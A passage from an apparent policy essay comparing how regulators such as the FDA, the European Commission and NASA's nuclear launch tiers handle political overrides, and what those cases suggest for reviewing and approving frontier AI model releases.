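Written reasons are probably the most important check, because the others depend on them. Korman could test Sebelius's decision against the FDA's normal practice because she had explained it. While the Commission failed to act on the application for maize 1507, it gave no reasons that a court could test, and the court could only tell it to continue the procedure. A duty to give reasons therefore needs a deadline, because an authority can otherwise avoid it by not deciding.

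Public advice helps if it comes before the decision and covers the authority's reasons for acting. If an authority finds a new argument after its advisers vote, it should go back to them, as the FDA could have done with amyloid. If there isn't time, it can at least publish the new argument alongside the original advice, so that readers can see the advisers never considered it.

The women who sued over Plan B could show that the restriction affected them personally, but courts offer less protection to people who think an agency has approved something dangerous, because they often can't show this. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the doctors who brought it neither took nor prescribed the drug and couldn't show that the rules had injured them. Lawsuits over a catastrophic AI risk would also be difficult,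 because almost everyone is exposed to a small chance of harm that hasn't happened yet.

A rule that sets which cases go to a political authority guards against selective intervention. Sebelius intervened on one politically sensitive drug, and Teva had no way to tell from the procedure that she might. The US government's interventions on AI models in June 2026 had the same defect. Under the nuclear tiers, a mission's sponsor can work out from the safety analysis whose approval it will need. A President also can't avoid a difficult decision by claiming that it belongs to someone else, though the science director can make it in the President's place.

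These are only a few cases, and most became famous because something went wrong. Overrides that turned out well, like the approval of selinexor, get less publicity and less study. We can therefore learn more from this evidence about how overrides go wrong than about how often they do.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These authorities all had far more time than OpenAI, which released Astra two days after rating it Critical. The FDA took ten months over Teva's application, and the court struck down the override 16 months after that. A ruling that came 16 months after Astra's release would concern a model that hardly anyone still used. Courts could move faster on AI, and agencies could prepare their reasons during testing, but following the FDA's or EFSA's timetable would slow releases enormously.

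The hazards were also easier to measure than those of AI. Doctors had prescribed emergency contraception for years before 2011. By 2019 the United States had launched 47 nuclear power systems on 31 missions, and physicists know roughly what a given dose of radiation does to a human body. Even so, a figure such as 1 in 1,000,000 comes from a model of rare accidents, not a count of them. Estimates of AI risk are much less precise. If estimates for a nuclear launch varied around the threshold as widely as the screeners' did in the invented case, the same launch would fall in Tier II or Tier III depending on whose number NASA used. An AI law might do better to sort systems by what testers can observe, such as whether a model has broken into a hardened network, much as the nuclear memorandum sorts reactors by their fuel.

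That uncertainty doesn't justify giving AI decisions to someone less senior. In the United States, the President or the President's science adviser decides whether to authorize a one-in-a-million chance of giving someone a radiation dose five times a radiation worker's annual limit. But in the invented case, a chief executive may accept a 5% chance of a $300 billion catastrophe.

Most of the approvals were reversible too. Biogen could stop selling aducanumab, although that wouldn't undo the brain bleeds some patients had suffered, and an EU authorization expires unless the company renews it. An authority could also approve an AI model for a limited period and require new evidence before extending the approval, as long as the model stays on the company's servers. Publishing a model's weights is closer to launching a rocket carrying plutonium. Since a later appeal can only assign blame, reviewers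 have to find the gaps in the analysis before the launch or release.
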